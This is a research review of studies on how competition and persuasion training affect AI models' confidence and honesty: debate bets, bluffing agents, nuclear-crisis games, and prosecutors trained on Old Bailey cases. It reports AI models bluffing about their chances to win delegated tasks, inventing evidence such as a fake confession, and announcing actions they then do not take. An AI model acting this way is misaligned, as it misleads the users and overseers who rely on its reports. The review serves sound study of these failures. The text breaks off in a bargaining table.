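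People also have motives that an AI may lack, such as wanting to think well of themselves. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues found that people gave good news about themselves more weight than bad news and adjusted their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment where participants' egos were not at stake. Soldà and colleagues note that other researchers have sometimes failed to replicate the preference for good news, or found the opposite. UniDistance Suisse reports further evidence that people protect their self-esteem. Participants became more optimistic about an outcome when researchers made it more important to their self-image, and those who got bad news played down its importance to them.

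Rewarding a model for winning debates doesn't give it self-esteem to protect, although a model trained on human writing might imitate people who have it. The size of the effects in humans is therefore a poor guide to how far an AI's confidence would shift, and the shift might not affect its decisions in the same way. When Möbius and colleagues changed people's beliefs about their ability, their decisions to enter a competition changed too, and this was as true of less biased people as of more biased ones. An AI's choices, however, can differ from what its private estimates would suggest.

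Schwardmann and colleagues found that the debaters' bias came partly from putting more work into arguments for their own side, apparently without allowing for how one-sided this made the arguments they had in mind. This cause does not depend on self-esteem, so a language model could make the same mistake if it wrote ten arguments for its assigned side and two for the other, then estimated its chances from what it had written.

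## How confident existing AI models are in debates, games and tasks

Released language models already overrate their chances in debates, games and ordinary tasks. Tests of these models give a baseline for judging the effects of competitive training, but they can't show that such training caused the overconfidence, because none compares a model with a version of it trained to compete.

### Debates that only one side can win

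Prasad and Nguyen ran four sets of 60 debates in 2025 with ten models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately bet from 0 to 100 to show its estimated chance of winning.

In the first set, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. In one of these three, the prompt also gave the exact chance of winning, 50%, and in another, the debaters could see each other's bets.

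| Debate | Opening bet | Bet after rebuttal | Closing bet | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that knew their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The two sides' chances must sum to 100%, so accurate bets would average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen could therefore tell that the debaters' bets were too high without having the debates judged. That helped, because the AI judges they tried often disagreed with each other, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on one debate. But the method can't show which of the two debaters was overconfident.

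Prasad and Nguyen say it is logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance. That is slightly too strong, because each debater bets after writing its latest speech but before reading its rival's, so the two have different information. But accurate debaters could both be this confident in at most a third of debates. In 100 debates there are only 100 wins, and accurate debaters' claims of 75% or more must come true at least three-quarters of the time, so they could make at most 133 such claims, of which at most 33 could be wrong. Whenever both sides make such a claim, one of them is wrong. Both sides were this confident in almost 62% of debates between different models. In debates between copies of the same model, the figure was close to the limit, so the high average bets are better evidence of overconfidence there.

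The timing of the bets might explain some of the overconfidence. The human debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study were biased partly because they had worked mostly on their own side's arguments. Similarly, a model had seen only its own speech when it placed its opening bet. By its closing bet it had a more balanced picture, having seen three of its own speeches and two of its rival's, yet its confidence had risen.

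Telling debaters to consider why their opponent might win cut the rise in their bets to about 3 points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), but their opening bets were still 17 points too high. When the prompt described the opponent as highly skilled, the average opening bet was 63.9%, almost the same as against an equal, but bets then rose by only 6.7 points. Opening bets seem to reflect the strength of a model's own case more than any comparison with its opponent.

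Confidence can also rise when models aren't competing. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect with the aim of agreeing on an answer. Models that defended their first answer became no less confident, and those that switched were often more confident in their new answer. Some of this increase is reasonable, because agreement between two models is evidence that the answer is right. That reason doesn't apply when two opposing debaters each become more confident of winning.

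### Confidence that others can see

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters opened with bets of 63.5% when opponents could see them and 64.1% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). If the debaters had exaggerated to intimidate their opponents, they should have bet more in public, so this gives no sign of deliberate inflation. When a debater's private explanation included a numerical estimate, the bet exceeded it about 15% of the time, whether bets were public or private. Prasad and Nguyen do quote some models that described their bets as strategic, so debaters may have bluffed occasionally.

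However, the debaters had little reason to bluff, since an opponent could not withdraw. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) tested what happens when an agent can earn more by exaggerating. A language model played an agent that earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. The agent knew its true chance of success and reported either high or low confidence. The user learned the result only after delegating the task, and could stop trusting an agent that failed too often.

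The researchers told the model its true odds of success, but it still bluffed, reporting high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. When it had to estimate its own accuracy on real tasks, the incentive made its reports less accurate and less informative.

Arghal and colleagues prove that completely honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If users expected honesty, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without harming its reputation. In some situations where the best strategy was to claim high confidence every time, the model did not always bluff. Training it to earn more fees could therefore make it bluff more.

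A user can't easily correct for these bluffs, because the report has only two levels and a false "high" looks the same as a true one. The agent in the earlier example was easier to correct because it always added 15 points to its estimate, which a client could subtract. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation, and that even a user who knew exactly how the model behaved could recover less than a third of the loss.

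Competitive instructions alone can also make models boast. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave groups of models the same tasks with and without a prompt saying that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". An AI rater scored their answers for puffery (exaggerated, unverifiable claims about one's own work), flattery, inflammatory language and personal attacks. The September 2025 experiment used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

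| Task for a group of four | Combined behaviour score, ordinary debate | With the competitive prompt | With the prompt and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a long search | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open-ended research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Puffery was the most common of these behaviours under pressure. The effect was much larger on tasks with no single right answer, where a boast is harder to disprove. The essays' factuality score also fell from 0.50 to 0.26. A judge that commented on the quality of the work reduced the boasting, but it also lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 0.20 to 0.10.

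This comparison shows an effect of competition, but only that of a competitive prompt on models that had already finished training. It also measures only expressed confidence. A model that called its proposal uniquely valuable might have privately given a modest estimate of its chances, but Ma and colleagues did not ask for one. They gave models a questionnaire after telling each one that it had won or lost, regardless of the real result. *The Hunger Game Debate* reports that Grok 4 always attributed its supposed victory to its performance, and o3 did so 98% of the time. But the only other explanation they could choose was competitive tactics, so these answers are weak evidence of whether the models overrated themselves.

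### Forecasts of success without an opponent

Models are at least as overconfident about many tasks that involve no opponent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then estimated the chance that the finished code was correct. In some runs, a copy made an estimate before or during the work.

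Later studies found similar errors on other tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked agents for their confidence during long tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict which open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis it could settle.

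| Study | Date | Forecast | Average forecast | Actual success | Overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, finished code | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Codex, finished code | 73% | 35% | 38 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, finished code | 61% | 27% | 34 |
| *Last Step Matters* | August 2026 | Long tasks, at the halfway point | 77% | 31% | 46 |
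| *Blind Spots* | October 2026 | GLM-5.2, before starting | – | – | 13 to 15 |
| *Blind Spots* | October 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, before starting | – | – | 38 to 41 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | November 2026 | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 51 |

Most of these gaps are larger than the 23 points by which different models overbet at the start of a debate. This doesn't show that competition reduces overconfidence, because the tasks were hard, and people and models alike tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks, whereas debaters win half the time by design. But the table does make it difficult to attribute the debaters' errors to competition, since ordinary training could have produced both those errors and the gaps in the table.

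ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a strong model from late 2026, still greatly overestimated how many mathematical conjectures it would solve. It predicted about 54 of 87 and solved 9. It would have earned a better quadratic score by forecasting 50% for every problem. However, its forecasts were informative, since it solved 24% of the problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance and 7% of the rest.

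The choice of problems probably widened the gap. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Even if the model's estimates were right on average across all open problems, it would tend to pick those where it had overestimated its chances. An agent that chooses its own contests can do the same, so it may be overconfident about the contests it enters without being overconfident in general.

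Unlike in debates, models' confidence fell during programming. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the work, average estimates of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, which ended up underconfident. Estimates fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so the drop didn't help identify failures. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), eight models that control agents in physical environments began by expecting near-complete success and also lowered their forecasts as they worked, but they generally remained too optimistic.

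The difference may arise because an agent working on a task sees its commands fail, while a debater sees only its opponent's claim that its argument has failed. This matters for competitive training because games differ in how much evidence players get before the result. A negotiator sees its offers refused, but a debater may get no sign that it is losing until the verdict.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favoured their own work. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 23 points higher for its own code than for other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were 19 points higher for GPT's code than for its own. The models were overconfident about both their own code and other models' code. A general tendency to accept plausible-looking work would explain this better than a tendency to overrate their own work.

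Prompting the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the overestimate from 38 to 26 points for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 34 to 21 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so the prompt made it less confident but no better at telling them apart. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for bad code, though the samples were too small to be sure of this. The debate prompt about why an opponent might win similarly directs the model towards evidence against its own success.

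### Chess with a hidden target

A game can also test a model's beliefs about its opponent. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which each player has a secret royal piece and wins by capturing the opponent's. Players can secretly transfer royal status to another piece during the game. On each turn, the model chose a move and separately gave probabilities for where the enemy's royal piece was. Its opponent was a simple program that ignored these probabilities, so the model had nothing to gain by exaggerating them.

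In the results, published in August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. An accurate player would have been right at least 31 times on average, but the model was right once. Other models did better in small samples:

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
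| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a larger limit on output | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

This is overprecision about an opponent's secret, which is different from overestimating one's own strength. The task was also close to impossible, because once the rules no longer fixed which piece was royal, Joshi found no method that reliably beat giving each of the opponent's pieces an equal probability. The model's mistake was therefore to give high probabilities instead of reporting that it didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also an extreme case, since an earlier benchmark had ranked it the worst calibrated of 15 models.

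The model's stated beliefs often had little to do with its moves. Joshi examined 91 captures on turns where the model had named at least two possible royal pieces, and in 74% of them the model took a piece it hadn't named. In one game it gave one square a 70% chance of holding the royal piece and another a 20% chance, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece turned out to be royal, and the model won. Training on wins alone would have reinforced the false estimate along with the winning move.

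### Simulated nuclear crises

Deterrence experiments need to record what a model expects, announces and does, as *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players forecast their rival's next action, announced their own intentions and then chose their actions simultaneously. Their actions could differ from their announcements.

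The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. An action counted as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched announcement | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive | Average error in forecasting the rival |
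|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6 points too aggressive |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 55 points too aggressive |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 43 points too restrained |

On about a quarter of its turns, Gemini announced stronger action than it took, which is the closest thing here to a bluff. Claude more often did the reverse. It usually kept its word when the stakes were low, but about two-thirds of its more serious actions went beyond what it had announced. So models do show rivals something different from what they plan to do, but not always by exaggerating.

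GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from its rivals than they showed. In the theories of war discussed earlier, optimism makes leaders bolder, but in games without a deadline GPT-5.2 was the most cautious of the three models and lost all four of its games against the others. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games. Its forecasts were about the rival's next move, and Payne reports no estimates of the models' own chances of winning, so the experiment can't show whether any of them overestimated those chances, which is the kind of overconfidence that matters for deterrence.

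The models also wrote assessments of their own abilities, but recognizing a possible bias didn't always restrain them. In one game, Claude wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

Threats rarely worked. Payne counted 285 of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and rivals de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. Claude's threats succeeded 29% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27%, although Payne judged that GPT-5.2 often failed to back its threats with action. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. An agent would gain little from looking confident against such rivals, because in Gannon and Zhang's model the advantage of doing so comes from opponents who back down.

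The design may explain some of this stubbornness. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and several scenarios warned that backing down would be disastrous. A model could learn from these instructions alone that boldness is rewarded, without overestimating its chances. There were only 21 games, so the differences between models may also depend on particular scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changes what models decide.

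The rules of the game can also make deterrence ineffective. *Age of LLM* (June 2026) describes a strategy game in which two models compete with limited information about each other and can send messages and ultimatums. Nuclear launches were common, usually between turns 16 and 23. The paper attributes the failure of deterrence largely to the game's mechanics, which resolve launches in secret. Rivals don't see the preparations for a launch, so they can't back down in response.

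## Experiments that train AI models to persuade

Several research groups have trained models to persuade and compared them with versions that lacked this training, which tests of released models don't do. They mostly measured whether the models said false things. None privately asked a trained model how likely it was to be right, so their results are only indirect evidence about overconfidence.

### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

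In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built persuasion games from 1,221 trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and another plays a juror. The prosecutor receives a list of the evidence and decides what to tell the juror. The juror sees only a summary of the case and the prosecutor's speeches, and nobody speaks for the defence. Because the list is fixed, any witness or document not on it is invented, which makes falsehoods easier to count than in an open-ended debate.

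The prosecutor makes three speeches. After each one, the juror gives its probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prosecutor's reward is

final probability of guilt − starting probability + 0.1 × format score

where the format score encourages the model to lay out its reasoning and argument correctly. The instructions tell the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it is, or on whether the defendant was really guilty.

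Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by an average of 0.49, and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After training, both models raised it by 0.86, so a juror that started at 10% ended at about 96% on average. The number of invented claims also grew, from about one per game to more than six.

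In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B began with the real evidence, which moved the juror from 10% to 45%. In its second speech, it invented a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera, even though the Old Bailey records end in 1913, before such cameras existed.

Qwen3-4B used false information in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against the neutral one. The fabrication also carried over to two games that the models had not trained on, one in which a seller describes a house and another in which a nutritionist advises a patient. In these games, Qwen3-8B's invented claims more than doubled.

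The model that played the juror also checked the speeches for invention and ten other tactics that Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Human reviewers of 30 games agreed with 95% of its judgments about these tactics. One of the tactics, "belief coercion", means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach, which is close to expressing confidence. In the theft case, the prosecutor said the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%, and in a forgery case Qwen3-8B put it at 98% or higher. Belief coercion was among the three tactics that grew most in training. But the count includes simple demands to convict and any stated probability, even one that the evidence supports well. The increase therefore shows that the prosecutors became more assertive, but it doesn't show that they claimed more confidence than they held.

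Assertive speeches also tended to do better. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 games, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions, and found that belief coercion, invention and distortion were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability. Logical argument was also associated with a high final probability. These are correlations, and the one for belief coercion could arise because prosecutors state higher probabilities to a juror that already agrees. In the forgery case, for example, the juror was already at 92% when the prosecutor claimed 98%.

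The juror was unusually easy to exploit, because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also used reinforcement learning to train persuaders, but they relied on a theory in which the listener is rational and knows the persuader's strategy. In that theory, a persuader can gain by choosing what to reveal, but it cannot raise the listener's belief on average. If a listener correctly expects 10% of defendants to be guilty, its final probabilities of guilt must also average 10%, because it knows what a strong case looks like and treats the lack of one as evidence of innocence.

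On average, Wei's juror raised its estimate of the probability of guilt from 10% to about 96%. Some rise was reasonable, since the 10% came from an instruction and not from the real share of guilty defendants. But the juror never learned how often prosecutors invent evidence, so it could not discount what they said.

### Did the prosecutors recognise their own inventions?

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutors could tell that the claims they invented were false, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing self-deception. They saved each model before training, halfway through and at the end, and collected 100 invented claims from each version. They then asked every version whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

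They asked the model in two ways. In the direct version, it saw the case and the evidence list and judged the claim outside any trial. In the other, it played the prosecutor again, with the trial replayed up to just before the invention. The judge then interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the court record.

When judging the same false claims, versions from later in training accepted more of them as true. All versions also accepted more of them in the prosecutor's role than outside it. However, the claims that models invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, perhaps because they were more blatant. When a model judges its own latest inventions, its poorer judgement therefore makes errors more likely, while the inventions' blatancy may make them less likely.

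Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was not deliberate, because the models failed to recognise it. That is a reasonable conclusion about what the models could recognise, but it leaves open why they got worse. Training might have bent their judgement towards whatever helps to convict. It might have damaged their ability to check claims against a list. Or it might have made them readier to answer "true" to anything. These explanations predict different results on claims of other kinds:

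| Effect of training | False claims that help the prosecution | False claims that help the defence | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement bent towards winning | Accepts more | Accepts no more, or fewer | Little overall change |
| Loss of skill | Accepts more | Accepts more | Accepts fewer |
| Drift towards "true" | Accepts more | Accepts more | Accepts more |

Prosecutors invented all the claims in the test, so nearly all of them belong in the first column, where the three explanations predict the same result. Testing true claims as well would have distinguished a loss of skill from a drift towards answering "true", and testing false claims that favoured the defendant would have shown whether the error was self-serving.

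The effect of the prosecutor's role looks more like motivated error, but it could have a more ordinary explanation. In that version of the test, the model could see its own earlier speeches, which may have contained related made-up claims. A model that tends to stay consistent with what it has already written would then accept more claims even without a bias towards winning. The role also raised acceptance consistently, so training does not seem to have created this effect.

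Some items were borderline too. In the case of a man tried for shooting a neighbour he had mistaken for a ghost, one sample claim was that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. Wei and colleagues had told the auditing model not to count statements about missing evidence as inventions, so this item arguably shouldn't have been in the test. A model could accept the claim just because the list contains no such report.

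The prosecutors' written reasoning, which the juror doesn't see, gives mixed evidence on whether they knowingly make things up. Before its last speech in the forgery case, Qwen3-8B planned to present "a bank record or receipt" and a witness who had either overheard the defendant or seen him at work. A model reading from a list would not need to leave such details open, so it seems to have been deciding what to invent. In an assault case, a Qwen3-4B prosecutor whose instructions listed the forbidden tactics wrote that it would make no false claims, then relied on a letter that didn't exist. This looks more like a sincere mistake, but the same reward shapes both the reasoning and the speeches, so writing such reassuring notes could be another habit learned in training.

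Wei and colleagues got better evidence of how the error affected the models by training new prosecutors to persuade and to recognise fabrications at the same time. Half the practice items were true and half were false, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but used about as many misaligned tactics per game as prosecutors without this training.

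Even after the prosecutors had learned to identify false claims when asked, they still made such claims in court. This suggests that their fabrication was closer to bluffing than to a failure to recognise what they had invented. They may not have used this knowledge while writing, because training rewarded identifying false claims separately from writing arguments.

These prosecutors had little to gain from self-deception in any case. In the theory of Trivers and von Hippel, believers have an advantage over liars because listeners catch some liars. Here the juror couldn't check claims, and the reward didn't penalize lying. A fairer test would need a juror that could question the prosecutor and punish contradictions.

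### Audiences that choose between two messages

El and Zou had two messages compete for the same audience, whereas the prosecutor in the Old Bailey games has no rival. A model wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed it to stay faithful to the source in all three settings.

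Twenty simulated people, all played by the model GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or article. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the messages that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind them. In the other, it also learned to predict what the audience members had thought of each message. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a second AI model checked the results for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second method:

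| Setting and model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Messages with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama: misrepresentation | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen: invented numbers | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama: invented numbers | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen: invented numbers | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
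| Social media, Llama: invented numbers | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, though from low levels. El and Zou report these changes as percentages of the starting rate, which makes some small increases look large. For example, Qwen's 189% increase on social media is about 3 extra false messages in every hundred. The abstract's summary of the election results also combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

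Training did benefit the persuader, at least for sales. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, almost exactly the share predicted using simulated customers.

The increase in falsehood depended partly on the audience. The first set of simulated people had short biographies, some borrowed from film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populist language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average, but invented numbers in campaign speeches did not.

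"Invented numbers" is also a narrow measure of disinformation. The checking model checked for figures that were not in the source, such as a report of 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. It would flag an accurate figure taken from elsewhere and miss a false statement that contained no number.

One pitch in the study comes closer to overconfidence. A trained model praised a watch case's "high-quality materials", while the untrained model didn't mention the materials at all. The praise may be true, but it expresses more confidence than the product description supports. El and Zou gave it as an example of a grey area and did not count such exaggerations separately.

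Competition may not have caused the trained models' behavior. Neither writer could mention or answer the other's message, so each only had to persuade the audience. A model trained on customers' ratings of one pitch at a time might have learned the same tricks. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones and with each other, so their results cannot separate the effect of competing from the effect of being trained to please an audience.

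### Opponents who can answer back

A defence lawyer with the same evidence list could have told the Old Bailey juror that no handwritten confession existed. Without an opponent, an invented document may never be exposed. Suppose inventing a document raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 65% if the opponent doesn't expose it, but lowers it to 30% if the opponent does. Inventing it then improves the debater's overall chance of winning only if the chance of exposure is below 43%.

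An early experiment supported this idea, though the debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had copies of a small Llama model debate questions about short stories. One copy defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained other copies to argue without an opponent, defending the right answer half the time.

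Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. Debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Lone advocates convinced the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story. The lone advocates quoted less, and by the end 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first.

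The lone advocates also seem to have learned tricks that suited one judge. Arnesen and colleagues checked whether the versions that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for lone advocates.

The judge's accuracy in four arrangements helps to show where the advantage came from:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
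|---|---|
| One advocate | 68% |
| An advocate for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both advocates' speeches side by side, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. The last two points may have come more from training than from replies, because the models in the first three rows had trained as lone advocates. Judgments were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. So an opponent can change which strategies work without refuting anything, because an unsupported speech looks weak beside one full of quotations.

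Later work has found that opponents help but can also exploit the judge. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic largely stopped the solver from exploiting the judge and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

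Critics can exploit the judge too, which is why they needed a word limit. A critic gets the same reward for persuading the judge that a correct solution is wrong as for finding a real mistake, so it has the same incentive to mislead as the solver. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They point out a key difference, which is that the solvers in that experiment could already do most of the problems before training.

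The effect of debate depends on the judge as well as the opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics, without training them to debate. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Developers who train debaters with an AI judge therefore cannot assume that debate will make the judge more accurate, as it did for people.

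These results may also apply better to falsehood than to overconfidence. An opponent can refute an invented letter by pointing to the evidence list, but a speaker's claim to be 98% sure is much harder to refute because no document records how sure the speaker should be. The opponent can argue that the evidence is weak, but it can also make a confident claim of its own. If the judge gives weight to confidence, adding an opponent might produce two overconfident speakers.

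None of the four training experiments can settle this, because their measures of confidence concern the audience or the wording of the speeches:

| Experiment | Measure of confidence | Measure of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | The juror's probability of guilt; whether the prosecutor dictates a probability or verdict | Invented and distorted evidence |
| El and Zou | None | Misrepresentation; numbers missing from the source |
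| Arnesen and colleagues | The judge's confidence in each answer | Whether the judge favours the right answer |
| Kenton and colleagues | The share of the judge's votes for the solver | Whether the solver's answer is correct |

These numbers don't measure whether training made a debater overconfident about winning or left it calibrated. Researchers could measure this with little extra work by collecting private bets like Prasad and Nguyen's before and after training.

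### Penalties and other remedies

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to make their prosecutors honest. Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions reduced their use by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B before any training. Fine-tuning the models on examples of clean persuasion reduced it further. But both improvements faded once the models were trained only to shift beliefs.

A penalty in the reward had a more lasting effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic in a game. Since the stubborn juror's probability could rise by at most 0.9, three tactics cancelled out even a perfect result. After 200 training steps, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer misaligned tactics than before training. Their persuasive effect rose by only 27% and 26%, whereas the original training had raised it by about 76% and 132%. The comparison is rough because the penalised models'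 instructions also listed the forbidden tactics.

Combining the penalty with clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, worked best. It reduced misaligned tactics by 72% and 61% and increased persuasive effect by 31% and 49%. In the case of the sailor's bag, a Qwen3-4B prosecutor trained this way moved the stubborn juror to 82% in two speeches, without the confession or the video.

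Penalties reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability to assign, more than they reduced false and distorted evidence. Overconfident language may be easier to train away than fabrication. But the penalty for giving the juror a probability applied whether or not the number was accurate, so a model could avoid it by leaving out numbers without becoming better calibrated.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) penalised models for misleading the listener, whatever tactics they used. In the main training task, a seller who knows five facts about a house tries to persuade a buyer to view it. Deception is measured by comparing the buyer's beliefs about those facts with the truth before and after the conversation, which can detect misleading omissions as well as lies. This measure agreed with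 human judgments of deception better than four alternatives did. It would need changes to detect overconfidence, because the seller knows all the facts and so has no uncertainty to misrepresent.

Training against this measure reduced deception to 0.11, from 0.49 in a standard version of the same model. The seller's average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Honesty may not have caused that loss, because a model that Abdulhai and colleagues trained only to maximise task reward also scored 0.40, with a deception score of 0.44.

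## Experiments that train AI agents to bargain and bid

Bargaining experiments can show whether failure makes an agent less bold, because a negotiator that demands too much may end up without a deal. By contrast, a prosecutor that overreaches in front of a trusting juror loses nothing. Several groups ran bargaining experiments in 2026, mostly with language models haggling over household goods. The researchers recorded offers, deals and false statements, but not how likely the agents thought they were to succeed.

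### How ignorance helped untrained models

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice, salt and bananas. The buyer had a private maximum it would pay, and the seller had a private minimum it would accept. The buyer's maximum was always above the seller's minimum, so a deal could always benefit both. In each round, both agents named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they hadn't traded after six rounds, both got nothing.

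There were four versions of the game. Both agents knew the other's limit, or only the seller did, or only the buyer did, or neither did. An uninformed agent knew only the range in which the other's limit lay. Economic theory suggests that the informed side should get most of the gain from trade, since it knows how far it can push its rival. But the uninformed side got more than half with all five models:

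| Model | Buyer's share when both were informed | Share of an uninformed buyer | Share of an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

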